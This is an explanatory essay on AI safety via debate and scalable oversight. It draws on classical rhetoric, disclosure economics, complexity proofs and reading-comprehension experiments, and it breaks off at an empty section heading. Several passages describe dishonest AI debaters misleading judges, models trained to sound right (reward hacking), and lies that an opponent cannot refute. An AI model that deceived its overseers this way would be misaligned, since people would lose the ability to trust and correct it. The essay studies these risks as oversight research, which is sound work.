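# Whether debate and criticism make arguments more reliable for well-informed audiences

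## What would it mean for debate to make arguments more reliable?

In a debate, two parties argue for opposing answers to a question, or one proposes an answer and the other objects, and a judge decides. The judge can be a person, a panel or an AI model. Courts have long relied on a version of debate, and since 2018 AI researchers have studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still recognise it after hearing capable opponents attack each other's arguments.

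Doubts about that hope go back at least to Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), a dialogue from around 380 BC. The orator Gorgias boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would appoint the orator. When Socrates questions him (around 459a in the standard numbering), Gorgias agrees that "the crowd" means people ignorant of medicine, and that the orator would be no more convincing than the doctor to people who know medicine. So someone who doesn't know a subject can be more persuasive than someone who does, provided that the listeners don't know it either. Gorgias considers this a convenience, because an orator can match the professionals after learning only one art.

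But Gorgias also says that when he visited the sick with his brother or other doctors, he often talked patients into medicine or surgery they had refused when the doctor recommended it. The skill that would win an unqualified man a post also got patients to follow sound advice. Persuasiveness, meaning how often an argument gets its audience to accept its conclusion, therefore differs from reliability, meaning how strongly the audience's acceptance indicates that the conclusion is true. The assembly in Gorgias's boast is easy to persuade, but its vote would not show who can practise medicine.

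Aristotle took a more hopeful view in *Rhetoric*. He wrote that true things and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in", so when judges decide wrongly, the speakers who argued the true side badly are to blame. In present-day terms, he was asserting a truth advantage, meaning that arguments for true claims persuade more often than equally skilled arguments for false ones. He did allow that some audiences cannot be instructed, and that even exact knowledge does not easily convince them. The matter is still open. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by AI language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) list whether true arguments will outcompete false ones once every side has persuasive technology among the central questions of their field.

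People who know medicine need a doctor's arguments least, so letting them choose the doctor, as Socrates's exchange suggests, leaves the hard case of a listener who must choose between two speakers without any knowledge of the subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether novices can make justified judgments about rival experts while remaining novices. On his account, they have some resources. A juror who did not see the crime can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Debate would add an opponent who knows the subject and has a reason to expose what the novice would miss.

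### Debate as a way to supervise AI

AI developers face Goldman's problem with AI systems in place of experts. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods by which people or weaker AI models supervise more capable AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as one such method. In the proposed game, two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses.

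Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents debating where a judge should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first agent points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each statement can change the judge's opinion, so the debate continues until one agent can think of nothing more to say that would change it. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

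Developers care about the judge's verdict because they can train on it. They often train a language model by rewarding answers that a person or another model approves of. If the judge cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound right. A judge who has heard both sides might judge more accurately. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had a solver propose a solution and a critic look for faults in it. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If the solver won six of the eight votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

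To find out whether having an opponent makes a difference, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that lacks one. The usual choice is consultancy, introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). A single consultant argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody argues the other side. Experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) added a simpler baseline in which the judge answers with no help. The two baselines test different things, since debate could beat consultancy without making judges more accurate than they would be on their own.

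Another complaint is that consultancy itself is a poor comparison, because an adviser ordered to defend an answer it would not have given is unusually bad, and almost anything looks good beside it. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the consultant work out its own answer and defend that.

### Selection, improvement and anticipation

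The claim that debate makes arguments more reliable can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Selection is the claim that audiences who hear an argument on each side pick the better one, even if neither argument changes. For example, the assembly might hear the doctor cross-examine the orator and then appoint the doctor. Improvement is the claim that authors repair the faults that objections show them, as when a colleague points out that two drugs interact and the doctor rewrites the prescription. Anticipation is the claim that authors who expect objections fix faults before anyone raises them, as when a doctor who expects other doctors in the audience looks up the interaction before speaking.

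Michael and colleagues make the case for anticipation in AI training. A debater cannot get away with claims that a capable opponent can convincingly refute, so training systems to win debates should teach them not to make such claims. Irving and colleagues rely on this idea even more. Under their proposal, no debate is needed after training. The system just states its answer, which should be good because a worse one would have lost in training.

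However, their game doesn't let debaters improve their answers during a debate. Suppose the agent that answered Alaska hears the case for Bali and says that Hawaii would be better still. That agent should lose, even if Hawaii is the best destination, because Bali only had to be better than Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from one another as they argue. They accept it because they are interested in fully trained debaters, who would have opened with their best answer.

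Each of the claims can be false while the others are true. An audience can reliably pick the better of two arguments when both are bad. An author can respond to an objection by removing the error, or by rewording the passage until the error is hard to find, and the critic may stop objecting either way. Someone who expects tough questions may check the facts, or may make claims too vague to refute. Most experiments on AI debate test selection. The debaters' answers stay fixed, and the researchers count how often judges choose the right one.

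### A measure of reliability

Suppose an audience hears many arguments, some for true claims and some for false ones. Two rates describe its behaviour: how often it accepts a claim that is true, and how often it accepts a claim that is false. The reliability of its acceptance is the ratio between them:

reliability ratio = P(accepted | true) / P(accepted | false)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted claim is true equal the odds before anyone argued multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, acceptance is no evidence that the claim is true.

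Suppose an audience judges 200 claims, 100 of them true. If it accepts 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, it accepts 110 claims, 80 of them true, so an accepted claim is 73% likely to be true. Now suppose everyone who argues before this audience trains in persuasion, and the acceptance rates rise to 90% and 75%. The audience accepts more true claims than before, but an accepted claim is only 55% likely to be true, because 75 of the 165 accepted claims are false. A stricter audience that accepts 60% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones accepts 65 claims, and 60 of them, or 92%, are true.

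| Audience | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | Ratio | Chance an accepted claim is true | Chance a rejected claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% | 22% |
| After training in persuasion | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% | 29% |
| Stricter | 60% | 5% | 12 | 92% | 30% |

The numbers are invented, but experiments have found a drop like the one from the first row to the second. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that an AI judge became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive, but more accurate as two opposing debaters did.

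The starting odds matter as much as the ratio. If only one claim in ten is true, a claim that the strict audience accepts is 57% likely to be true, while a claim that the original audience accepts is only 23% likely to be true. Experimenters who assign each side the right answer half the time set the starting odds at even. This makes comparison easier, but it is probably unlike most settings where people encounter arguments.

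A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that an audience is useful, since an audience could achieve one by accepting almost nothing. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) therefore sets separate targets for the two rates. It models a person who questions an AI system about a claim, rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. The review should accept a false claim with at most some small probability (soundness) and accept a true, honestly defended claim with at least some high probability (completeness). Adding checks improves soundness but reduces completeness, because the person or the system can make a mistake at every step. Suppose each check independently passes a true claim 95% of the time and a false one 50% of the time. Five checks then accept 77% of true claims and 3% of false ones, while ten checks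 accept 60% and 0.1%. Doubling the checks raises the ratio from about 25 to about 600, but the reviewer then rejects 40% of true claims instead of 23%.

How strict a verdict should be depends on its use. Elasky and colleagues point out that in training, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A patient deciding about urgent surgery might weigh the two errors differently.

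Many experiments report only the judge's accuracy. That is enough when the judge must choose between two answers and each is equally likely to be correct. A judge who is right 75% of the time then accepts an answer three times as often when it is true as when it is false. But accuracy can be misleading when the judge hears from only one consultant. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 74% of human consultancies overall, but consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived them 40% of the time. If half the consultants argued for the right answer, judges must have believed those consultants about 88% of the time. Judges were then about 2.2 times as likely to believe a consultant who was arguing for the right answer as one who was arguing for the wrong answer, and the consultants they believed were arguing for the right answer only about 69% of the time.

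None of these figures can be calculated without ground truth, the correct answers that experimenters use to score the judges. In their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with checkable final answers. They kept those answers out of the debate training because a developer who had them would train on them directly and need no judge. Ground truth is less certain outside mathematics. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions, and their debaters rated about one in eight of the official answers as arguable or wrong. On that basis, they estimated that even an ideal judge would score only about 92.5%, since judges were in effect working out what the question writer had in mind. Whatever questions they choose, experimenters can score debate only when the answers are known, although developers want to use it on questions that nobody can yet answer.

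### Four ways of being well-informed

An audience that has to judge arguments can have at least four kinds of knowledge, and a listener can have any of them without the rest. Socrates spoke of "those who know" as if knowing were a single condition.

One way debaters can differ from a judge is by having evidence the judge lacks, which is called an information gap. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and a software tool marked which of their quotations were genuine. Without the tool, they note, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

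Knowing a subject is different from having the evidence on a particular question. For Goldman, an expert has many true beliefs about a field and can reach true answers to new questions in it. A retired surgeon who has not seen a patient's scan knows the subject but lacks the evidence, while the patient has the scan but does not know enough medicine to interpret it.

A listener may lack that expertise and still be able to check a step. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference organiser checking a long timetable for conflicts. The organiser can easily compare two entries, though reviewing a long proof in one pass might take more attention than anyone has. A capability gap exists when the judge can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues write that when a critic says a computer program is wrong, such a judge can work through the critic's counterexample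 or merely note that the critic disagrees, which they call treating the objection as testimony. A judge who only notes the disagreement has to decide whom to believe, as Goldman's novice does.

The remaining condition is that the audience doesn't already hold a fixed wrong belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built their experiments around what judges believed before hearing any argument. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will readily accept that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, and will resist the truth, which is that it restricted an existing market, so the false side starts with an advantage. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study mostly started without a strong belief. The questions were about science-fiction stories they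 had not read, and in 91% of debates they began within five points of even odds. Their success is therefore weak evidence about judges who arrive convinced. Being well-informed does not guarantee that someone is free of fixed wrong beliefs, since when two specialists with the same data hold contradictory views, at least one of them is wrong.

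## Why should the truth win when both sides can object?

Aristotle thought that arguments for true claims have an advantage. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have each proposed a mechanism that would explain this advantage, and every one depends on an opponent who is free to object.

John Stuart Mill made the best-known informal case in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people can be confident in a belief only if everyone remains free to try to refute it. He wrote that even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody were allowed to question it. He also thought that people who know only their own side have no good grounds for holding it. He said they should hear the other side from someone who believes it, because a teacher who only reports the opposing arguments won't press them hard enough.

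Mill called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always survives persecution, and listed movements that governments had stamped out. He thought the real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it, until it surfaces in a period that tolerates it. He also thought open argument helps calmer bystanders who listen to both sides much more than it helps the people arguing, who often become more partisan. A judge in a debate is in the same position as those bystanders.

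The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, meaning one that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. Violence and rhetoric are symmetric weapons because they work equally well for either side. A tobacco company can commission a documentary as moving as a health agency's, so a side that relies on documentaries wins only when it has the better film-makers.

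Alexander had in mind a setting where everyone is charitable, intelligent and wise, which he conceded may never occur. His minimum standards for a productive debate include two people who both want to be there, accept that the other might correct them, and have no audience cheering them on. The debates that AI researchers study fail some of these standards by design, since each debater is trying to win rather than learn from the other.

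The LessWrong wiki entry *Asymmetric Weapons* records a warning from the writer Davis Kingsley that some methods favour the side that is wrong. Debate would do so on any question where the false answer is easier to argue. Alexander gives no way to recognise such questions in advance, but formal models of debate can identify some of them.

### Opposed interests and verifiable evidence

Economists started from a narrower problem, in which someone has to make a decision using information from people with a stake in the outcome. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost, including purchase price and fuel. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman may have left out something that would lead the customer to buy elsewhere.

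Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a customer who depends on interested parties for information still learns the truth. In their model, the interested parties know the facts and can withhold them but cannot lie, because the customer can verify whatever they disclose.

A suspicious customer may be able to learn the truth about a product without hearing a rival seller's objections. Suppose the customer assumes that any furnace whose fuel consumption is not disclosed is as inefficient as it could be. The seller of the most efficient furnace will then publish its figure. After that, silence can only mean that a furnace is second-best or worse, so the seller of the second-best furnace publishes too, and so on down the range. This works only if the customer knows what the seller could have disclosed and what the seller wants.

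A naive customer, who takes what sellers show at face value and never wonders what is missing, needs the sellers to have opposed interests. Suppose a gas dealer and an electric dealer each know everything about both furnaces, and the customer would choose gas after hearing all the facts. The customer is about to choose electric because nobody has mentioned that an electric furnace needs expensive new wiring. The gas dealer wants the sale and can win it by proving every relevant fact, since nothing the electric dealer adds can then change the customer's mind. Whenever the customer is about to make the wrong choice, one dealer gains by speaking up, so the only stable outcome is the choice the customer would have made with full information.

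Two dealers are enough only if, for every wrong decision, at least one of them prefers the right decision. If both earn more from expensive furnaces, neither will mention that a cheap one would do.

The dealer who has a reason to speak must also be able to prove the whole truth alone. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica found that a similar condition determines whether adding rivals, or making their interests more opposed, necessarily brings out more information. The condition is that each party can bring about any possible outcome that is more informative, whatever the others do. When this condition fails, rivals can reveal less than they would if they colluded.

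Milgrom and Roberts also assumed that the parties already had their evidence, but in practice somebody has to look for it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that two opposed advocates can have a better incentive to look than one neutral investigator. In a simplified version of their model, a court can act for side A, act for side B, or leave things as they are. It can't observe how hard people search, so it pays them according to its decision. Each search for one side's evidence succeeds half the time, and if evidence turns up for both sides, the court leaves things as they are.

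Suppose the court pays a single investigator whenever it acts. One search turns up evidence half the time. Two searches also turn up evidence on exactly one side half the time, so the second search adds nothing to the investigator's expected pay. Paying for inaction would be worse, since the investigator could collect the fee without searching. Now suppose the court hires two advocates and pays each when it acts for their side. An advocate who searches wins a quarter of the time, even against an opponent who also searches, while one who doesn't search never wins, so a large enough fee gets both sides investigated.

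That result depends on the court's promise to pay by outcome. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) studies experts who receive no such payments, search at their own expense and can hide what they find. Each expert then has less incentive to search when an opponent is also searching, and the judge can be better off consulting one biased expert than two with opposite biases. AI developers set the rewards in training, so their situation is closer to the one Dewatripont and Tirole describe.

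### Refuting a lie one step at a time

The customer in these models can verify anything a dealer discloses. But if an AI system justifies its answer with a calculation of a million steps, the calculation is hard to verify. Irving and colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They then used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how much a judge with limited time could settle.

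The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In Irving and colleagues' analogy, these are the questions that a judge can answer alone. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, finding a timetable without clashes may take a very long time, but checking one is easy. A judge can therefore settle NP questions if a single adviser presents a proof.

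Some claims have no short proof because they concern every possible reply. The claim that a certain move wins a game of Go is like this, since it has to hold whatever the opponent does. Consider a debate in which Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob makes one reply, y. Alice can win if

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

or in words, if there is a statement x such that for every reply y, the judge H, considering the question q, decides for her. The judge never goes through all the replies, because Bob wants to win and will pick the most damaging one. Every further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE. That class contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and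 also problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. An amateur who has no idea which opening is better can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

Debate can reduce a long calculation to something a judge can check. For example, suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments of 50 each, which total 51,200. Alice says they total 51,300. The judge has time to look up only one payment and do a little arithmetic.

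Alice must first give separate totals for the two halves of the ledger, and the judge checks that these add up to 51,300. Her overall total is wrong, so at least one of these totals is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256 payments and gives a total for each, and Bob chooses again. After ten rounds there is one payment left, and the judge looks it up. If Alice puts the whole error in one payment, the debate goes as follows.

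| Round | Payments in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,700 | 25,600 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,900 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,700 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 1 | 150 | 50 |

Splitting the error between the two halves doesn't help Alice, because then both are wrong and Bob can pick either. Bob also can't win with a false objection. If Alice's total is correct, she can give correct totals at every step, and the last payment will match the ledger.

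The judge does ten additions and one look-up instead of 1,023 additions. Without Bob, a judge who looked up ten payments at random would find a single false payment about 1% of the time. Doubling the ledger adds only one round, so about a million payments would take 20 rounds. But Bob has to have added up the payments himself to know which half is wrong.

Irving and colleagues point out that halving breaks down when the calculation involves chance. If Alice simulates next month's weather, she could choose the random events so that each day follows plausibly from the one before and only the final result is wildly improbable. Bob would have no single step to object to. One remedy is to argue about the probabilities themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol in which one debater states the probability of each next outcome in the calculation, and the judge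 intervenes only if the other debater stops the debate to dispute one of those figures.

### How much must the judge inspect?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little a judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript combined that a judge must inspect to decide correctly.

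In the central construction, Alice lays out a calculation as a circuit, a network of logic gates that each combine two bits into one, and writes down every gate's output. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob named, then three more bits, which are that gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, this comes to at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Most of these bits identify the gate. Naming one gate among 1,024 takes ten bits, just as Bob's ten choices in the ledger example picked out one payment.

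With this method, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, and so any problem that a debate of polynomial length can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They also proved that if the answer depends on every one of the question's n bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n of them. For a question of a million bits, that minimum is about 20. They give 20 as roughly the number the judge must read however complex the problem is, but their upper bound depends on the size of the circuit that solves it. For a circuit of a trillion gates, it guarantees only that 43 bits are enough, though that is still very little to read.

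Only the judge saves time, though. Alice's transcript is as long as the calculation, and the proof assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's task stays this small when the debaters have realistic limits. Earlier work, including *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), had extended other guarantees to such debaters.

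Human judges don't work like logic gates, so several recent papers represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no to any question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) takes this approach and looks for debates that consult the oracle as rarely as possible. In such models, the right answer is the one a long calculation would reach if it could ask for human judgement whenever needed. If people answer the small questions put to the oracle wrongly, even a perfect debate will reach whatever conclusion follows from those mistakes.

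### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

These proofs also assume that debaters already know how to win in front of their judge, whereas an AI system in training has to learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it. They also doubt that PSPACE is a good guide to what advanced AI systems will know. They argue that even a very capable system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of PSPACE problems, and that its advantage over people will more likely come from facts it has learned about the world.

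In one model, a Proposer answers a series of questions and a Responder argues against each answer. Both see the judge's verdict but never the true answer, and neither knows which of several possible judges they face.

In one example, the Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and can use either of two arguments. If it uses the sound argument, the judge reaches the right answer whatever the Responder replies. If it uses the unsound one, the judge adopts whichever answer the Responder names. A Proposer that picks at random will start with the wrong answer and the unsound argument a quarter of the time. If the Responder simply repeats the Proposer's answer, that Proposer wins every round and has no reason to change, so on average the pair is wrong at least a quarter of the time, however long training lasts. If the Responder always contradicts the Proposer, the pair makes at most 1.5 mistakes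 in total on average.

A Responder whose goal is to minimise its losses in the worst case has no reason not to repeat the answer it is supposed to attack. In the worst case, the Proposer always has an unbeatable argument, so the Responder loses every round whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues recommend scoring the Responder only on the rounds it could have won.

Even with that correction, opposition can slow learning. Lechner and colleagues constructed a set of possible judges with which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate to find the truth are wrong at most once. If the best cooperating debaters would make at most d errors with a perfect judge, then for some sets of judges, k false verdicts cause a number of errors proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, the errors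 grow roughly in proportion to k alone. Lechner and colleagues chose these cases to be difficult, and actual training may not run into them. But the cases show that a judge who is nearly always right does not guarantee a system that is nearly always right.

### Questions on which honesty loses

Irving and colleagues included one small experiment in their proposal. Two programs saw the same handwritten digit, made different claims about which number it was, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a neural network that acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. That fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to a number in advance. The successful lies mostly involved a few digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8. Irving and colleagues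 suspect that the rules caused this, because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one could not show a gap where an 8 would have a line.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a general model from this game. A world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, then reveals one feature in each of N rounds. They left out lies about features, reasoning that an opponent would point them out and the judge could check. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

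If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the truth wins, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

The honest side can lose when its case takes longer to prove. Suppose that a building is safe only if all 12 of its fire doors work, that each door is as likely to be broken as not, and that each debater can show the judge ten doors. If all 12 work, the honest debater can show ten working doors, but the judge will still think there is only a 25% chance that the other two both work. The opponent can win by avoiding those two doors. If the building were unsafe, the honest debater could prove it by showing one broken door.

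On other questions, the verdict can change until the last fact is known. If the debate is about whether the number of working doors is odd or even, the judge learns nothing from seeing eleven of the twelve, because the last door could make the number odd or even. If working doors are rare but all twelve happen to work, the judge never expects the next one to work, so each new door reverses a confident verdict.

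A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that looks decisive but has a remedy. In the holiday debate, the passport objection seemed to rule out Bali until the other agent used a turn to point out the expedited service. If every such objection takes several turns to answer, the honest debater runs out of turns.

Debate does better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence, which is roughly true of the pros and cons of buying a car. Each argument then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, so both debaters should use their strongest arguments, and it doesn't matter who goes first. But a time limit can still reverse the result. Suppose the odds start even, two arguments for buying the car each multiply the odds in favour by 8, and four arguments against buying it each multiply the odds against by 4. All six arguments together put the odds at 4 to 1 against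 buying (256 to 64). In a two-round debate, each side has time for only two arguments, so the judge ends up at 4 to 1 in favour (64 to 16).

The model also provides a way to detect an inaccurate debate without knowing the truth. If the result changes a lot depending on who speaks last, the debate is probably far from accurate. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar test: asking the judge for an opinion after each statement and checking whether it is still changing a lot at the end.

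The ledger debate would have failed under these rules. The total depends on all 1,024 payments, so an honest debater who could reveal only one payment per round would need 1,024 rounds to be sure of winning. Halving takes ten rounds because Alice has to commit to subtotals, and Bob can challenge a false one. Kovařík and Carey left high-level claims like these subtotals out of their model but consider them critical to whether debate works. Irving and colleagues say that summarising the evidence and letting the opponent challenge the summary works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but they don't know whether it works in general. It is hard to say what the subtotals would be in a dispute over which of two immigration policies is better.

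### What the results take for granted

In all of these models, the argument ends at something the judge can check, such as a fuel figure, a payment, a gate or a pixel. They also assume that someone who would gain by exposing a falsehood can find it. The gas dealer knows every fact about both furnaces, and the Bob who checks Alice's circuit has unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues warn that a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and suggest having copies of the same system debate each other. Even equally strong debaters could not refute a false argument if no participant could find its flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to solve this problem.

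The theorems also assume that the judge follows the rules. In the ledger debate, the judge must count one false payment against Alice even if every other figure she gave was right. Irving and colleagues note that people may find this unintuitive and would then need explicit instructions. If Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues argue that debate is limited only by the debaters once the judge is capable enough, but they don't know whether people are.

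Real debaters also don't play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hope that systems close to perfect play would make honest mistakes without trying to mislead, but they admit this hope is "far from a solid argument".

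## Does debate help judges who cannot see the evidence?

To test whether debate helps real judges, researchers needed questions that only the debaters could answer. Many used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Because the stories are invented, a judge who hasn't read one can rarely guess the answer. A question counts as hard if most readers got it wrong with 45 seconds to search the story, but readers with unlimited time got it right. Experimenters keep the right answer and one tempting wrong answer and assign a debater to each.

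One question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both debaters can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, but the honest debater can add that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

In the later experiments, software verifies the quotations, but a quotation can't show that the story has no bounty hunters. The judge has to reason that the other debater would have quoted any mention of them, much as a suspicious customer draws conclusions from what a furnace seller leaves out.

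### Arguments that added nothing

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers, who produced 2,944 short arguments, half of them for wrong answers. Each argument came with up to three quotations. There was only one round, so the writers did not reply to each other. Three judges, drawn from 194 crowdworkers, answered each question. They had 90 seconds to look at the story and any arguments or quotations shown with it.

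Some judges saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges were right 63% to 70% of the time with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the quotations added, and 68% to 72% with the arguments added too, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

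One possible explanation was the lack of rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore paid writers to add a round of counter-arguments. They also used better judges, the top 16 of 32 freelancers, and gave them up to five minutes with the story. With the story and quotations, judges answered 75% of questions correctly and 17% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw arguments and counter-arguments, they answered 72% correctly and 21% wrongly. When the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure, the error rate fell to about 13% with or without arguments. The arguments made no statistically significant difference to any of these results.

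Neither experiment included consultancy. Both were hard tests of debate, because even the judges who saw no arguments had the story and the best quotations each side could find. The experiments tested whether arguments help once opponents have picked out the evidence, and found no sign that they do.

### Human debaters, then AI ones

Michael and colleagues did not let judges see any of the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from a university debating team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. They chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, which averaged 2.7 rounds, and in 74% of 96 consultancies, which averaged 4. At 84% accuracy, judges accepted an answer about five times as often when it was true as when it was false, compared with 2.2 times in consultancy.

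The debate judges did better than the consultancy judges even though they saw less of the story, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent doesn't dispute it, so debaters need fewer quotations to support it. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In the debates they got wrong, the most common problem, at 46%, was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the participants changed in the meantime.

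When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. It also argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%).

The following year, Khan and colleagues got a different result with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. Debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The researchers chose 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. These judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions across all conditions, and were right 88% of the time after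 a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The same model scored 92.5% when given the whole story, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between its scores with no evidence and with all of it.

| Debaters | Judges | Rounds | Accuracy without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers, 2022 | 194 crowdworkers | 1 | 72–74%, with story and quotations | Not tested | 68–72% |
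| Human writers, 2022 | 16 freelancers | 2 | 75%, with story and quotations | Not tested | 72% |
| Human debaters, 2023 | 19 participants | 2.7 on average | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Same participants | 3.8 on average | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | 21 people | 3 | 60%, with nothing | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | 48%, with nothing | 54% | 76% |

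The null results and the gains can be reconciled because the judges in the later experiments had no evidence except what the debaters showed them, so any genuine quotation helped. Khan and colleagues also tried debates with quotations alone, with arguments alone and with both, and their AI judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. As in the 2022 experiments, the evidence selected by the two opponents was useful, while the arguments around it helped the wrong side more.

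Kenton and colleagues extended the test to two more tasks with a hidden article, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Three of the judges did better with debate than with consultancy or no help. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than by guessing from the question. Judges who could read the article did best.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

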